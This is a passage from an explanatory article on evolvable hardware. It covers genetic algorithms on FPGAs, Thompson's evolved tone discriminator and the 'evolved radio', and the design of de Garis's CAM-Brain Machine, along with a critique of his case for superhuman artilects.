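# Evolvable hardware, artificial brains and the prospect of superhuman machine minds

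## What is evolvable hardware, and why was it expected to lead to artificial brains?

Evolvable hardware is electronic circuitry designed by variation and selection instead of by an engineer. A computer generates random circuits, measures how well each one does some task, discards the poor performers and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. After hundreds of rounds, this process may produce a circuit that does the task well. The field took shape in the early 1990s, after chips that users could rewire at will came on the market. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher then working in Japan, became its most ambitious advocate. He expected evolvable hardware to make artificial brains practical to build. He also expected their successors, which he named artilects (from "artificial intellects"), to exceed human mental capacity by many orders of magnitude.

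### A chip that a string of bits can rewire

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory in a generic state for the user to configure, unlike an ordinary chip, whose wiring is already fixed. Sipper, Sanchez and colleagues (1997), in *A Phylogenetic, Ontogenetic, and Epigenetic View of Bio-Inspired Hardware Systems*, describe it as an array of logic cells in a mesh of possible connections. A single string of bits, the bitstream, specifies what each cell computes, which cells connect to which, and how the array connects to the outside world.

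Loading a different bitstream turns the same piece of silicon into a different circuit. A program, by contrast, is a list of instructions that a fixed machine carries out in order.

The smallest interesting case is a logic cell with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Specifying what the cell does takes four bits, one for the output at each combination of inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11). In that order, 0001 is the function AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1), and 0110 is XOR, or "exclusive or" (output 1 only if the inputs differ). There are sixteen possible four-bit strings, so the cell has sixteen possible functions. A cell with four inputs, a common size, needs sixteen bits.

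In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995), Adrian Thompson uses the two-input cell to introduce the idea that underlies the whole field. He suggests that the memory holding an FPGA's configuration can serve as a genotype, the encoded description from which a candidate circuit is built. Anything that can rewrite those bits can then redesign the hardware.

### Breeding a circuit

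The usual method for rewriting the string is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of candidate strings, often random. A fitness function scores each candidate's behaviour, and the better candidates become parents of the next generation. Crossover cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the pieces to produce offspring, and mutation flips a few of the offspring's bits. The cycle then repeats.

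Suppose the aim is XOR, whose correct outputs are 0110, and the fitness function counts how many of the four outputs are right. A random start might produce the strings 1011, 0001, 1100 and 0011. The first two each get one output right, and the last two each get two. The algorithm keeps the two better strings, cuts both after the first bit and swaps the tails. One child is 1011, which gets only one output right. The other is 0100, which gets three. The algorithm then flips a random bit of 0100. Three of the four possible flips make the string worse, and selection discards the result. The fourth gives 0110, a perfect score, reached without any knowledge of what XOR means or how to build it.

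The toy case doesn't need evolution. It has only sixteen possible strings, so a person could try them all, and anyone who can write down the scoring table for XOR already has the answer. Sipper and colleagues make this second criticism of much early work in the field, because an engineer who has a complete table of the outputs a circuit should produce can simply store it in a memory chip. Evolution is useful when someone can measure success without knowing what a successful circuit looks like. The designer's work then shifts to devising the test, and Sipper and colleagues say that choosing how to assign fitness is often the most difficult part.

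Real genotypes are longer, and every added bit doubles the number of candidates. *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) describes a modest working system in which a genetic algorithm tunes a filter for electronic pulses. The algorithm sets four numbers inside a filter that people designed, and does not invent the wiring. The genotype has 40 bits, which allows about a trillion strings, and the population has 125 members. A small processor holds the population and does the selecting, crossing and mutating, while the filter on the FPGA supplies the scores. The designers deliberately kept the elite, the best candidates that survive from one generation to the next, small. With a larger elite, the search usually got stuck in a local optimum, a candidate that beats all its near relatives but is much worse than the best one available.

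In extrinsic evolution, software scores every candidate in simulation, and only the final winner is put on a chip. In intrinsic evolution, each candidate is scored on how well it performs the task on the physical chip. Thompson credits de Garis with coining both terms. Extrinsic evolution suits chips that tolerate only a few reconfigurations. With intrinsic evolution, a high-scoring circuit has already worked on real hardware, including any features that nobody knows how to simulate. In intrinsic experiments of the 1990s, the population was still a file on an ordinary computer, and researchers normally tested the candidates one at a time on a single physical circuit.

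The search's success depends on evolvability, which is how readily mutation and selection produce improvements in a given encoding and medium. XOR is an easy case, because from any wrong string, flipping at least one of the bits raises the score. If the fitness function gave a point only for a perfect XOR, the search could find the right four bits only by chance. In *The Artilect War*, a book-length statement of his views, de Garis (2001) treats evolvability as the concept on which everything else depends. He writes that if evolution is the only way to build some product and the product's evolvability is low, "all is lost". He also calls getting circuits to evolve "a black art" and admits that he had no theory of how to raise their evolvability.

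### What a brain is made of

A neuron, or brain cell, receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. The junction where an axon meets another neuron is a synapse. Each synapse weights the signal passing through it, and the receiving neuron adds up the weighted signals. If the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down its own axon. A larger total produces more frequent spikes.

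In a 2008 paper with the same title as his book *The Artilect War*, de Garis gives the round numbers on which his later estimates depend. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons (10^11), each connected to roughly ten thousand others (10^4), for a total of about a quadrillion synapses (10^15). It runs on about 20 watts.

The human genome has around three billion letters, far too few to list each of the brain's quadrillion connections. Sipper and colleagues conclude that the genome can supply only a basic structure, which interaction with the world then modifies. Anyone hoping to evolve an artificial brain from a string of bits faces the same problem.

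### How the idea arose

De Garis's work on chips grew out of his work on simulated neurons. For his doctorate in Brussels, which he began in about 1989, he used networks of at most 16 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others. He wrote the weight of each connection as eight bits, so a network of 16 neurons, with 256 connections, could be described by a string of 2,048 bits. The number of possible strings has 617 digits, and nobody could say in advance which of them were any good, but it was easy to score one. De Garis let the network's output signals control the angles of a pair of simulated stick legs and measured how far the legs walked. Networks that produced longer walks were given more offspring. By his own account, he got the legs to walk with "a few tricks".

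De Garis reasoned that if one network could produce one behaviour, a second could produce another. He moved on to a simulated four-legged creature, Lizzy, with a separate network for each behaviour. He then evolved networks to detect signals and others to make simple decisions, such as switching to a given action when one input was strong and another weak. He thought that enough of these modules wired together could fairly be called an artificial brain. In *Genetic programming artificial nervous systems artificial embryos and embryological electronics* (1991), he argued that evolution makes it possible to build systems whose internal dynamics are probably too complicated to analyse. He also looked forward to special hardware, "Darwin Machines", in which circuits would grow and be tested.

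At that point he had no such hardware. His computer slowed visibly once Lizzy had about a dozen modules. In the summer of 1992, while visiting George Mason University in Virginia, he asked an electronic engineer how electronics might speed things up. The engineer mentioned FPGAs, which de Garis had never heard of. He had spent years evolving strings of bits, so he immediately pictured the configuring string as a chromosome, and he asked whether he could reload it without limit. The engineer said he could, if the chip stored its configuration in ordinary rewritable memory.

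De Garis calls himself the father of the field, though others also contributed to it. Sipper and colleagues trace the idea of using a chip's configuration as a genome to an earlier writer, Atmar, and name de Garis and the Japanese engineer Tetsuya Higuchi as more recent proponents. Higuchi's work on evolvable hardware also dates from around 1992, and de Garis co-authored one of his early papers.

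The first FPGAs were poorly suited to evolvable hardware. Their bitstreams were tens of thousands of bits long, and many random bitstreams would produce short circuits. The Xilinx 6200 series of chips eased both problems in the mid-1990s. Any bitstream gave a viable circuit, and users could reconfigure one cell without reloading the rest.

By then de Garis had a much larger goal. In 1993 he joined ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, and announced that he would build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. He planned to use the CAM-Brain Machine, a special-purpose computer made of FPGAs. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) define an artificial brain as an assemblage of tens of thousands or more evolved neural modules, arranged in an architecture that humans specify. Because this definition covers only how the brain is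 built, an assemblage could satisfy it without being at all intelligent.

### From chips to artilects

De Garis's argument that reconfigurable chips would lead to superhuman minds changed little from the 1990s to 2008. Its steps are as follows.

1. **Brains are too complex to design.** A quadrillion connections is beyond any team of engineers working from a blueprint. Nor could they copy the original, since neuroscience in 2001 knew very little about how a densely connected circuit of neurons does what it does.

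2. **Evolution needs no understanding of the solution.** A genetic algorithm uses only the score, so the inner complexity of a candidate makes no difference to the procedure. De Garis calls this "complexity independence" and regards it as the great strength of the method. It means that evolved circuits could be more intricate, and therefore more capable, than anything a person could design or even follow.

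3. **Reconfigurable chips make evolution fast.** Testing candidates takes up most of the time in an evolutionary run, and a chip can run a candidate circuit far faster than software can simulate it. De Garis suggested putting the test environment into electronics as well, right beside the evolving circuit. In an article for Times Higher Education, he gave the speed of his own machine as about one second to evolve a module of more than 1,000 neurons.

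4. **Evolved modules can be joined into a brain.** "Evolutionary engineers" choose a function for each module and evolve it separately. "Brain architects" then decide how to connect the modules, up to 64,000 of them in the machine he was building.

5. **Shrinking components will carry such brains far past ours.** The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year or two since the 1960s, a trend known as Moore's law. De Garis extrapolated it to one bit per atom by about 2020. An object the size of an apple contains roughly a trillion trillion atoms, and he saw no reason to stop at apples.

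All five steps rest on an appeal to biology. Evolution has already produced intelligent, conscious creatures out of molecules, so de Garis takes it as settled that building them is possible, and he thinks copying nature's approach closely is an obvious way to do it. He does not think raw computing power is enough. In the 2001 book he reports that colleagues accused him of assuming this, and he replies that critics who ask for something more may be right. In 2008 he wrote that the best supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate and still "far from being intelligent by human standards". He attributed this to a lack of knowledge about how brain circuits perform intelligent tasks, and he expected molecular-scale instruments to supply that knowledge. On his account, then, brain builders will need the understanding that evolution was supposed to make unnecessary.

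The reasoning conflates four claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first and most modest is that evolution can find useful circuits, which a single good filter or robot controller would establish. The second, that evolution can find brain-like circuits, is a much larger claim because it concerns how the search behaves as the target grows from a few dozen parts towards a quadrillion. The third, that machines can out-compute brains, is about physics and manufacturing, and its truth doesn't depend on whether circuits are evolved or designed by hand. The fourth, that more computing gives a greater mind, is about the nature of intelligence, and neither a successful experiment in circuit evolution nor a computer with one bit on every atom would prove it.

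## What can evolution find in a chip that an engineer would not, and can anyone understand it?

The best-known evidence that evolution can find useful circuits is an experiment Adrian Thompson ran at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. In two or three weeks, he evolved a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, on a chip with none of the parts an engineer would use to measure time. The circuit used very few components and worked best on the patch of silicon where it had evolved. After months of analysis, some of its mechanism was still unexplained.

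### Dropping the designer's rules

Digital engineers keep their circuits understandable by ignoring most of what transistors do. A logic gate is a small, very strong amplifier. Its output voltage moves quickly to one of two extremes, which designers read as 0 and 1, but on the way it passes through every value in between. Designers hide these intermediate values with a clock, a regular electrical pulse that makes the rest of the circuit wait until the outputs have settled. They also divide a large circuit into modules and restrict how the modules can affect one another.

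Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, argued that such rules exist to make design manageable for people. An evolutionary algorithm scores only what the whole circuit does, so the rules can be dropped. They demonstrated this with a robot that steered away from walls, using a few dozen bits of memory and some simple storage elements to turn sonar echoes directly into motor pulses. Gordon and Bentley's survey of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, adds that the genetic algorithm also decided whether the controller followed a clock. The winning controller mixed clocked and unclocked behaviour.

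Thompson had also evolved an oscillator from 100 simulated gates, which Layzell (1998) describes in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. Each gate responded in about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), yet the circuit's output repeated only every quarter of a millisecond. The circuit combined two fast oscillations of almost the same frequency, which drift slowly in and out of step. This mechanism was easy to find because anyone can inspect every point of a simulated circuit, but the inside of a real chip is much harder to examine.

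### The tone discriminator

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA. He used a 10 × 10 corner of a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell could exchange signals only with its four neighbours. Eighteen bits set what each cell computed and where its signals went, so the genotype was 1,800 bits long.

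The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to be 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave the circuit no clock, which would have let it count ticks, and no resistor and capacitor, which would have let it compare the wave with the time the capacitor takes to charge. A signal crosses one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 100,000 and every 1,000,000 nanoseconds, so the cells had to produce a response thousands of times slower than their own. Thompson writes that "many people thought this would not be possible."

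He started with 50 random strings. In each generation the best string passed unchanged to the next, and the other 49 places went to offspring of parents chosen by rank. Crossover happened 70% of the time, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. To test a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst and gave one reading per burst. The score was, apart from a constant multiplier:

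score = | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could go high for either tone. The multiplier doesn't matter because selection depended only on the ranking.

The two constants, k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973, correct a small flaw in the measurement. If a circuit connects its input directly to its output, the output is high half the time whichever tone is playing, so the circuit should score zero. But the integrator's readings for the two tones differed by a little under 1%. When Thompson left both constants at 1, that difference made copying the input a local optimum that the search couldn't escape.

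An earlier kind of test had failed too. It registered only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1, so a small move in the right direction earned no credit unless it crossed the threshold. Adding up the voltage itself rewarded these small improvements.

The best of the 50 initial random circuits held its output at 5 volts whatever the input, and it scored highest only because of measurement noise. By generation 220, the best circuit copied its input with a very fast ripple added. By generation 650, the output stayed mostly high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, the output for the 1 kHz tone was almost perfectly steady.

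That neat response then disappeared. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very odd waveforms. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer", because the gates were no longer doing logic. By generation 2,800 the output had reversed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. At generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, though rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 and saw no further change.

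Fifty candidates over 5,000 generations make 250,000 tests. At five seconds each, they take 1.25 million seconds, or about 14 and a half days, which is consistent with the two to three weeks Thompson reports. There are 2^1800 possible strings, or about 7 × 10^541, so the run tried only a minute fraction of them. The record of gradual improvement suggests that it succeeded because better circuits tended to lie near passable ones. Gordon and Bentley add that many mutations leave the score unchanged, so a population can drift through long chains of equally good circuits until it gets close to a better one. Thompson's population had become genetically uniform before its scores began to rise, when, according to standard theory, the search should have been over.

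### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson first traced every route through the cells and wires that could end at the output. Only about half the cells lay on such a route. A program then picked cells at random and clamped their outputs at a fixed 0 or 1, keeping each clamp that did no harm. The program missed the influence of a few cells because it was so small, so he tested these by watching the oscilloscope for stray spikes, several minutes at a time. When he could clamp no more, he had a working circuit of 32 cells. *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, a popular account from Christ's College, Cambridge, gives 37 components, five of them unconnected, but Thompson's paper gives 32. He thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

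Some of the cells that Thompson couldn't clamp without changing the circuit's behaviour had no wired path to the output. Clamping those in the top-left corner caused only a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Another cell, at the bottom right, was essential even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

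He and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, then spent months trying to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. They called its workings "bizarre", according to Gordon and Bentley. The output changed only when the input wave fell from high to low. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the wave going high, the feedback loops froze, and they stayed that way until it fell again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output had taken the right value for the length of the pulse that had just ended, although no one could detect any activity in the circuit while the loops were frozen.

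The two men looked hard for hidden activity. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse, and a detector they built caught no stray signals. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. They also went back through the evolutionary record to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. On a logic diagram it was identical to its immediate predecessor, which didn't respond. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. They guessed that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly gained or lost charge during each pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

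They could explain the rest of the circuit's behaviour. Whatever the pulse left behind changed how one group of gates oscillated just afterwards, and the other gates turned this difference into a steady output. The cells with no wired path to the output lay beside or along the connections between these groups and fine-tuned the delays there. The analysis also settled the practical worry that a circuit with so many feedback loops might run well for weeks and then go wrong. The high half of each wave cycle forced the gates back to the same fixed state, so errors had little chance to build up. An engineer could rely on this reset without knowing how the circuit measured time.

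### A circuit fitted to one patch of silicon

The finished circuit also worked on tones that had not been used during its evolution. At about 31 °C, the temperature at which it had evolved, its output was a steady 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for tones below 1.6 kHz. Temperature shifted those limits. Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. At 43 °C the output began to flicker for the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it flickered for the 1 kHz tone. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range to which the population had been exposed during evolution, a range that Layzell calls small by conventional standards.

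Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The score of the circuit that had been best fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best member also scored lower, and again a different member worked perfectly. The population contained circuits suited to either region, although the best one at any given time was specialized for the region it had evolved in.

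This gave Thompson a plan for making evolved circuits dependable. He would take about ten nominally identical chips from different production batches, hold them at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score each candidate circuit on its performance across all of them. The chips could run side by side, so evolution would take no longer. He was hopeful but said success was not certain.

He then built a rig of this kind with five chips and named it the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley report that he kept the chips at the extremes of the conditions he cared about, restarted evolution from the old tone-discriminator population, and got some robustness in four cases out of five. In a later run, Thompson and Layzell tested candidates over the same range of conditions but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which evolution could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and an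 ordinary digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, so this time the circuit did not depend on any unexplained property of the silicon.

The wider testing and the new clock may both have contributed to this, but the run doesn't show which mattered more. A trick that works on only one chip adds little to a circuit's score when the circuit is tested on five, and the clock removed the need for an exotic way of keeping time. The circuit was still unusual, with many brief transient signals, and Thompson took it as a sign that evolution can find dependable digital designs that human methods would miss.

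### The same experiment on modern chips

Work on evolving FPGA bitstreams largely stopped after Xilinx withdrew the XC6200 series. It resumed when programmers worked out the undocumented bitstream of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter first measured how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, in which logic blocks in a chain fire one after another, and loaded it onto four iCE40s in the same room. It ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Conventional digital designs leave enough slack to absorb such differences, but an evolved circuit without a clock may depend on them.

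Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator to hit a set frequency, repeating one of Thompson's early tasks. The best circuit reached the maximum score after about 75 generations, although its frequency later wandered by as much as 100 Hz from the target. On two other chips of the same model it produced no output, and on a third it ran at around 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output died, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. The failures on the other chips were much worse than the 7% loss Thompson saw, but he had moved his circuit within one chip. Whitley's circuit had also evolved on only one chip, and the score did not reward portability.

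A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported successfully repeating the tone discriminator itself on an iCE40, with over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than previous approaches. Thompson's result was therefore not specific to one discontinued chip.

In *Using Evolutionary Computation to Optimize Task Performance of Unclocked, Recurrent Boolean Circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) took a less radical approach. They wired 100 small lookup tables together at random, with feedback and no clock, then let evolution change the tables but not the wiring. Each table had five inputs and so needed 32 bits, or 3,200 bits for the whole network. Because the chip can rewrite a table in under a microsecond, they could test a million networks in several hours, four times as many as Thompson tested in weeks.

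The main task was to recognise handwritten digits. To fit the small board, the researchers cut each image from 784 pixels to 32 bits, which lost so much detail that even a good conventional neural network would get only about 87% of the digits right. The usual method for a random network of this kind, which is to leave it unchanged and train a simple classifier on its outputs, got about 31%. After 10,000 generations, the evolved network reached almost 60% without a classifier, while processing over three million digits a second. A network of 500 tables reached 70% or more in limited tests.

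Two smaller tasks involved timing. A network of 24 tables learned to make its output flicker faster for larger input numbers, with a correlation of 0.98 between number and rate. Another, of 100 tables, learned in fewer than 250 generations to repeat a stream of bits without error after a delay of three steps. It had no memory components, so the stored bits existed only as signals in transit and charge on the wiring. Like the tone discriminator, it used physical properties that digital designers try to hide. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues report no trial on a second chip, so it is unclear how well their networks would work on another one.

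### The oscillator that was a radio

An evolved circuit can also pass its test without doing the job the experimenter intended. The standard example comes from Layzell's evolvable motherboard, a board of programmable switches he built for studying evolved circuits made of ordinary components. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, with no capacitors to set the timing.

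Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. The rest of the score rewarded a steady frequency close to the target, measured from 20 samples over about two milliseconds. He foresaw one way a circuit could earn points without oscillating, by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so he gave no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or less.

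Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but, on an oscilloscope, showed only a weak signal of fluctuating frequency. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial. The test did not require a circuit to generate the signal itself. Layzell said in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor".

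Other circuits on the motherboard also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the true oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After a reload they ran whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%.

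Bird and Layzell nevertheless see value in the radio. A simulation's programmer decides in advance which outside influences can reach a circuit, so no simulated run would have produced a radio unless someone had thought to include radio waves. On a physical board, evolution could build a sensor for an influence that nobody had anticipated. For the same reason, nobody could list in advance everything a finished circuit might depend on.

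### Does opaque mean unpredictable?

De Garis accepted opacity as a drawback of the method. He considered evolution superior engineering but inferior science, because it gives builders something that works but that they cannot explain. He inferred that the behaviour of evolved minds would be unpredictable, even to their makers.

The experiments support his description of the method better than they support the inference. The tone discriminator's timing mechanism remained unexplained, but Thompson knew which frequencies gave which output and how heat moved the boundary between them. The radio's mechanism turned out to be simple, though its behaviour had surprised everyone. Not knowing how a circuit works makes its behaviour harder to predict, but people can often predict a system they can't explain, provided they have tested it in conditions like those it will meet.

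Testing over wider conditions is therefore one reply to de Garis, and the Evolvatron shows that it can work for temperature, voltage and differences between chips. It has worked less well for inputs. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments in which Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers while testing it on only some of the possible input combinations. The circuits never learned to multiply in general, even when each generation was tested on a new random selection. That task has just 64 input combinations, whereas a circuit with 80 inputs, which Gordon and Bentley also consider, has 2^80. Testing them all at a million a second would take nearly 40 billion years. A circuit with feedback is harder still to test, because it can respond differently to the same input depending on what came before. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* objects more generally that a circuit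 people can't fully understand is hard or even impossible to verify fully.

The other reply is to restrict what evolution may build. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved circuits from ordinary logic gates and forbade feedback, so each circuit's output depends only on its present inputs. Apart from a short delay, such a circuit behaves in hardware as it does in simulation. Engineers can then use formal verification to prove mathematically that it meets its specification for every possible input, whether a person or an algorithm designed it. The restriction rules out circuits like the tone discriminator, which worked only because evolution was not held to the rules of digital design.

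Formal proof also needs an exact statement of what the circuit should do. A line of arithmetic is enough for a multiplier, but the statement for a mind would have to cover how it should behave in every situation, and writing that would be hardly easier than designing the mind.

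## How was the CAM-Brain Machine meant to grow a brain, and what did it achieve?

De Garis hoped to avoid that task by having the CAM-Brain Machine evolve each module of the brain separately, for a job simple enough that a person could write the test for it. Genobyte, a small company in Boulder, Colorado, built the machine, and it evolved modules of about a thousand neurons in a few seconds each. But nobody assembled the modules into the planned brain, which was meant to control a robot kitten.

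### A cube that grows neurons

CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together at each tick of a clock. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and the states of its neighbours. De Garis first grew neural networks in such a grid with a huge list of rules. The three-dimensional version needed more than 60,000 (de Garis and Korkin, 2001, *An artificial brain*), far too many to build into a chip. In 1996 his group at ATR switched to a much simpler model, CoDi (for "collect and distribute"). Michael Korkin, Genobyte's founder, designed the hardware to run it.

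A CoDi module is a cube with 24 cells along each edge, or 13,824 in all. Opposite faces connect, so a fibre that grows out through the top comes back in at the bottom. Each cell becomes a neuron, a piece of axon, a piece of dendrite or a blank. Only one cell in each 2 × 2 × 3 block can be a neuron, which limits a module to 1,152 neurons.

The genotype marks which of those sites hold neurons, and it gives every cell in the cube six growth bits, one per face. At the first tick, each neuron reads its six bits. A 1 turns the blank cell touching that face into axon, and a 0 turns it into dendrite. At the next tick, each blank cell beside a new piece of fibre reads the fibre's bit for the face where they touch. The blank cell becomes more of the same fibre if the bit is 1, but the fibre doesn't grow that way if it is 0. Every new cell also stores a pointer to the cell it grew from. After several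 hundred ticks the fibres have no room left to spread, and growth stops. De Garis and colleagues describe a slightly different version in their report on the machine, in which every neuron has exactly five inputs and one output.

The pointers then steer the signals. A signal is a single bit, either a spike or nothing. In an axon it moves away from the neuron, against the pointers, until it reaches a synapse, where the axon meets a dendrite. It then follows the dendrite's pointers to the neuron from which the dendrite grew. A dendrite cell that receives several signals at once passes on their XOR, which is 1 only if an odd number of spikes arrived, so two simultaneous spikes cancel out.

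Each neuron contains a four-bit accumulator, a counter with 16 possible values. The genotype gives each face of the neuron a sign. A spike arriving through a positive face adds one to the count, and one arriving through a negative face subtracts one. When the count exceeds a threshold, usually 2, the counter returns to zero and the neuron sends a spike down its axon at the next tick. Korkin told Bioprocess Online (1999) that the network had "a much higher degree of biological relevance", but its synapses were only positive or negative, whereas those in de Garis's doctoral networks could vary in strength.

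Like the human genome, CoDi's genotype was a developmental encoding, meaning that it held instructions for growing a circuit instead of a list of its parts. But it was long. A module of at most 1,152 neurons needed 91,008 bits, of which 82,944 (6 × 13,824) were growth bits and the rest set the neurons' positions, directions and signs. The genotypes for a full brain of 32,768 modules would therefore take about three billion bits. The human genome holds roughly twice as much, for a brain with more than 2,000 times as many neurons.

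### Turning spikes into a score

To score a module, the machine had to compare a string of 0s and 1s with the experimenter's target, which might be a smoothly varying signal for a motor. Counting the spikes over time was too slow. Modules might be chained 20 or 30 deep, so the group feared that the kitten would react to a waved finger many seconds late. Counting how many output cells fired at each tick gave a jerky signal. The group settled on convolution, in which every spike sets off the same short sequence of numbers, called a filter, and overlapping sequences add up.

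De Garis and colleagues illustrate this with the spike train 1101001, earliest bit first, and the filter 1, 4, 9, 5, −2. The spikes come at ticks 0, 1, 3 and 6, and each starts its own copy of the filter:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike at 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | | |
| Spike at 1 | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | |
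| Spike at 3 | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | |
| Spike at 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| **Output** | 1 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

A dedicated part of the hardware compared the bottom row with the target values at each tick and added up the sizes of the differences. A smaller total meant a fitter module. The group also devised a way to convert a smooth curve back into spikes, by subtracting a copy of the filter wherever one would fit under the curve. Converting a test curve into spikes and back introduced an error of only about 2%.

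Even with an accurate code, a module may not evolve to produce the right spikes. In simulation, one module evolved to trace three periods of a sine curve. Another evolved to halve its input, turning 600 into roughly 300 and 400 into roughly 200. But when de Garis and Korkin set a random curve as the target, their best module followed it fairly well only for a limited time. They called this limit the module's "evolvable capacity" and proposed splitting any long movement into slices, each with its own module.

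### Thousands of modules, one at a time

The machine had 72 FPGAs from Xilinx's XC6200 series. Each held 192 cells, and a single module filled all 72 chips. To run a brain, the machine would load one module, run it for 96 ticks, save its output spikes in memory and switch to the next module, which it had been loading in the background. Each module could take inputs from the saved outputs of up to 180 others. People would choose those connections and draw them with ordinary circuit-design software.

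The memory had room for 32,768 modules of 1,152 neurons each, or about 37.7 million neurons, which de Garis often rounded up to 40 million. No more than 1,152 neurons would be active at any moment. Later descriptions give 75 million because the number of modules had roughly doubled, to about 64,000. In 2002 de Garis wrote of "nearly 100 million", but he was still describing 64,000 modules of about 1,000 neurons, so this looks like generous rounding. All these figures refer to the machine's capacity, which nobody ever filled.

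The machine ran its modules in turn, so a large brain was slow. De Garis and colleagues wrote that controlling a robot in real time would require 50 to 100 ticks per module, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 ticks a second. With 10,000 modules, the machine could give each one more than 900 ticks a second. With 32,768, by the group's figures, each would get about 288, close to the 300 updates a second given in Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*. With 64,000, each would get about half as many. The full-sized brain would therefore have been too slow to meet the group's own standard for real-time control.

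The CAM-Brain Machine evolved modules much faster than the special-purpose MIT computer that the group had used before. A large run meant 60,000 tests of up to 1,000 ticks each. At the machine's top speed of 11 million ticks a second, the tests would take about five and a half seconds, plus a little for growth. The same run took up to 69 minutes on the MIT computer. De Garis's usual figure of "about a second" fits a smaller run of around 10,000 tests. Even at five and a half seconds per module, the machine could evolve all 32,768 modules in about two days.

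Someone would still have to invent a fitness function for each of the 32,768 modules. At one a day, that would take one person 90 years. De Garis and colleagues assumed that each module would take half an hour to design, including its inputs, target output and connections, and concluded that four people could design the whole brain in two years. De Garis and Korkin later estimated that 64,000 modules would need a team of 16, still at half an hour each, although doubling the modules should only have doubled the team to eight.

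Neither estimate includes time for finding out why a group of connected modules doesn't work. McLennan (1999) also noted in *Building Artificial Brains*, a paper for a university course on hope and hype in AI, that the group believed a single thousand-neuron module was beyond human design, yet expected people to design the connections between 32,000 of them. McLennan found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving those connections too.

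### What the modules could do

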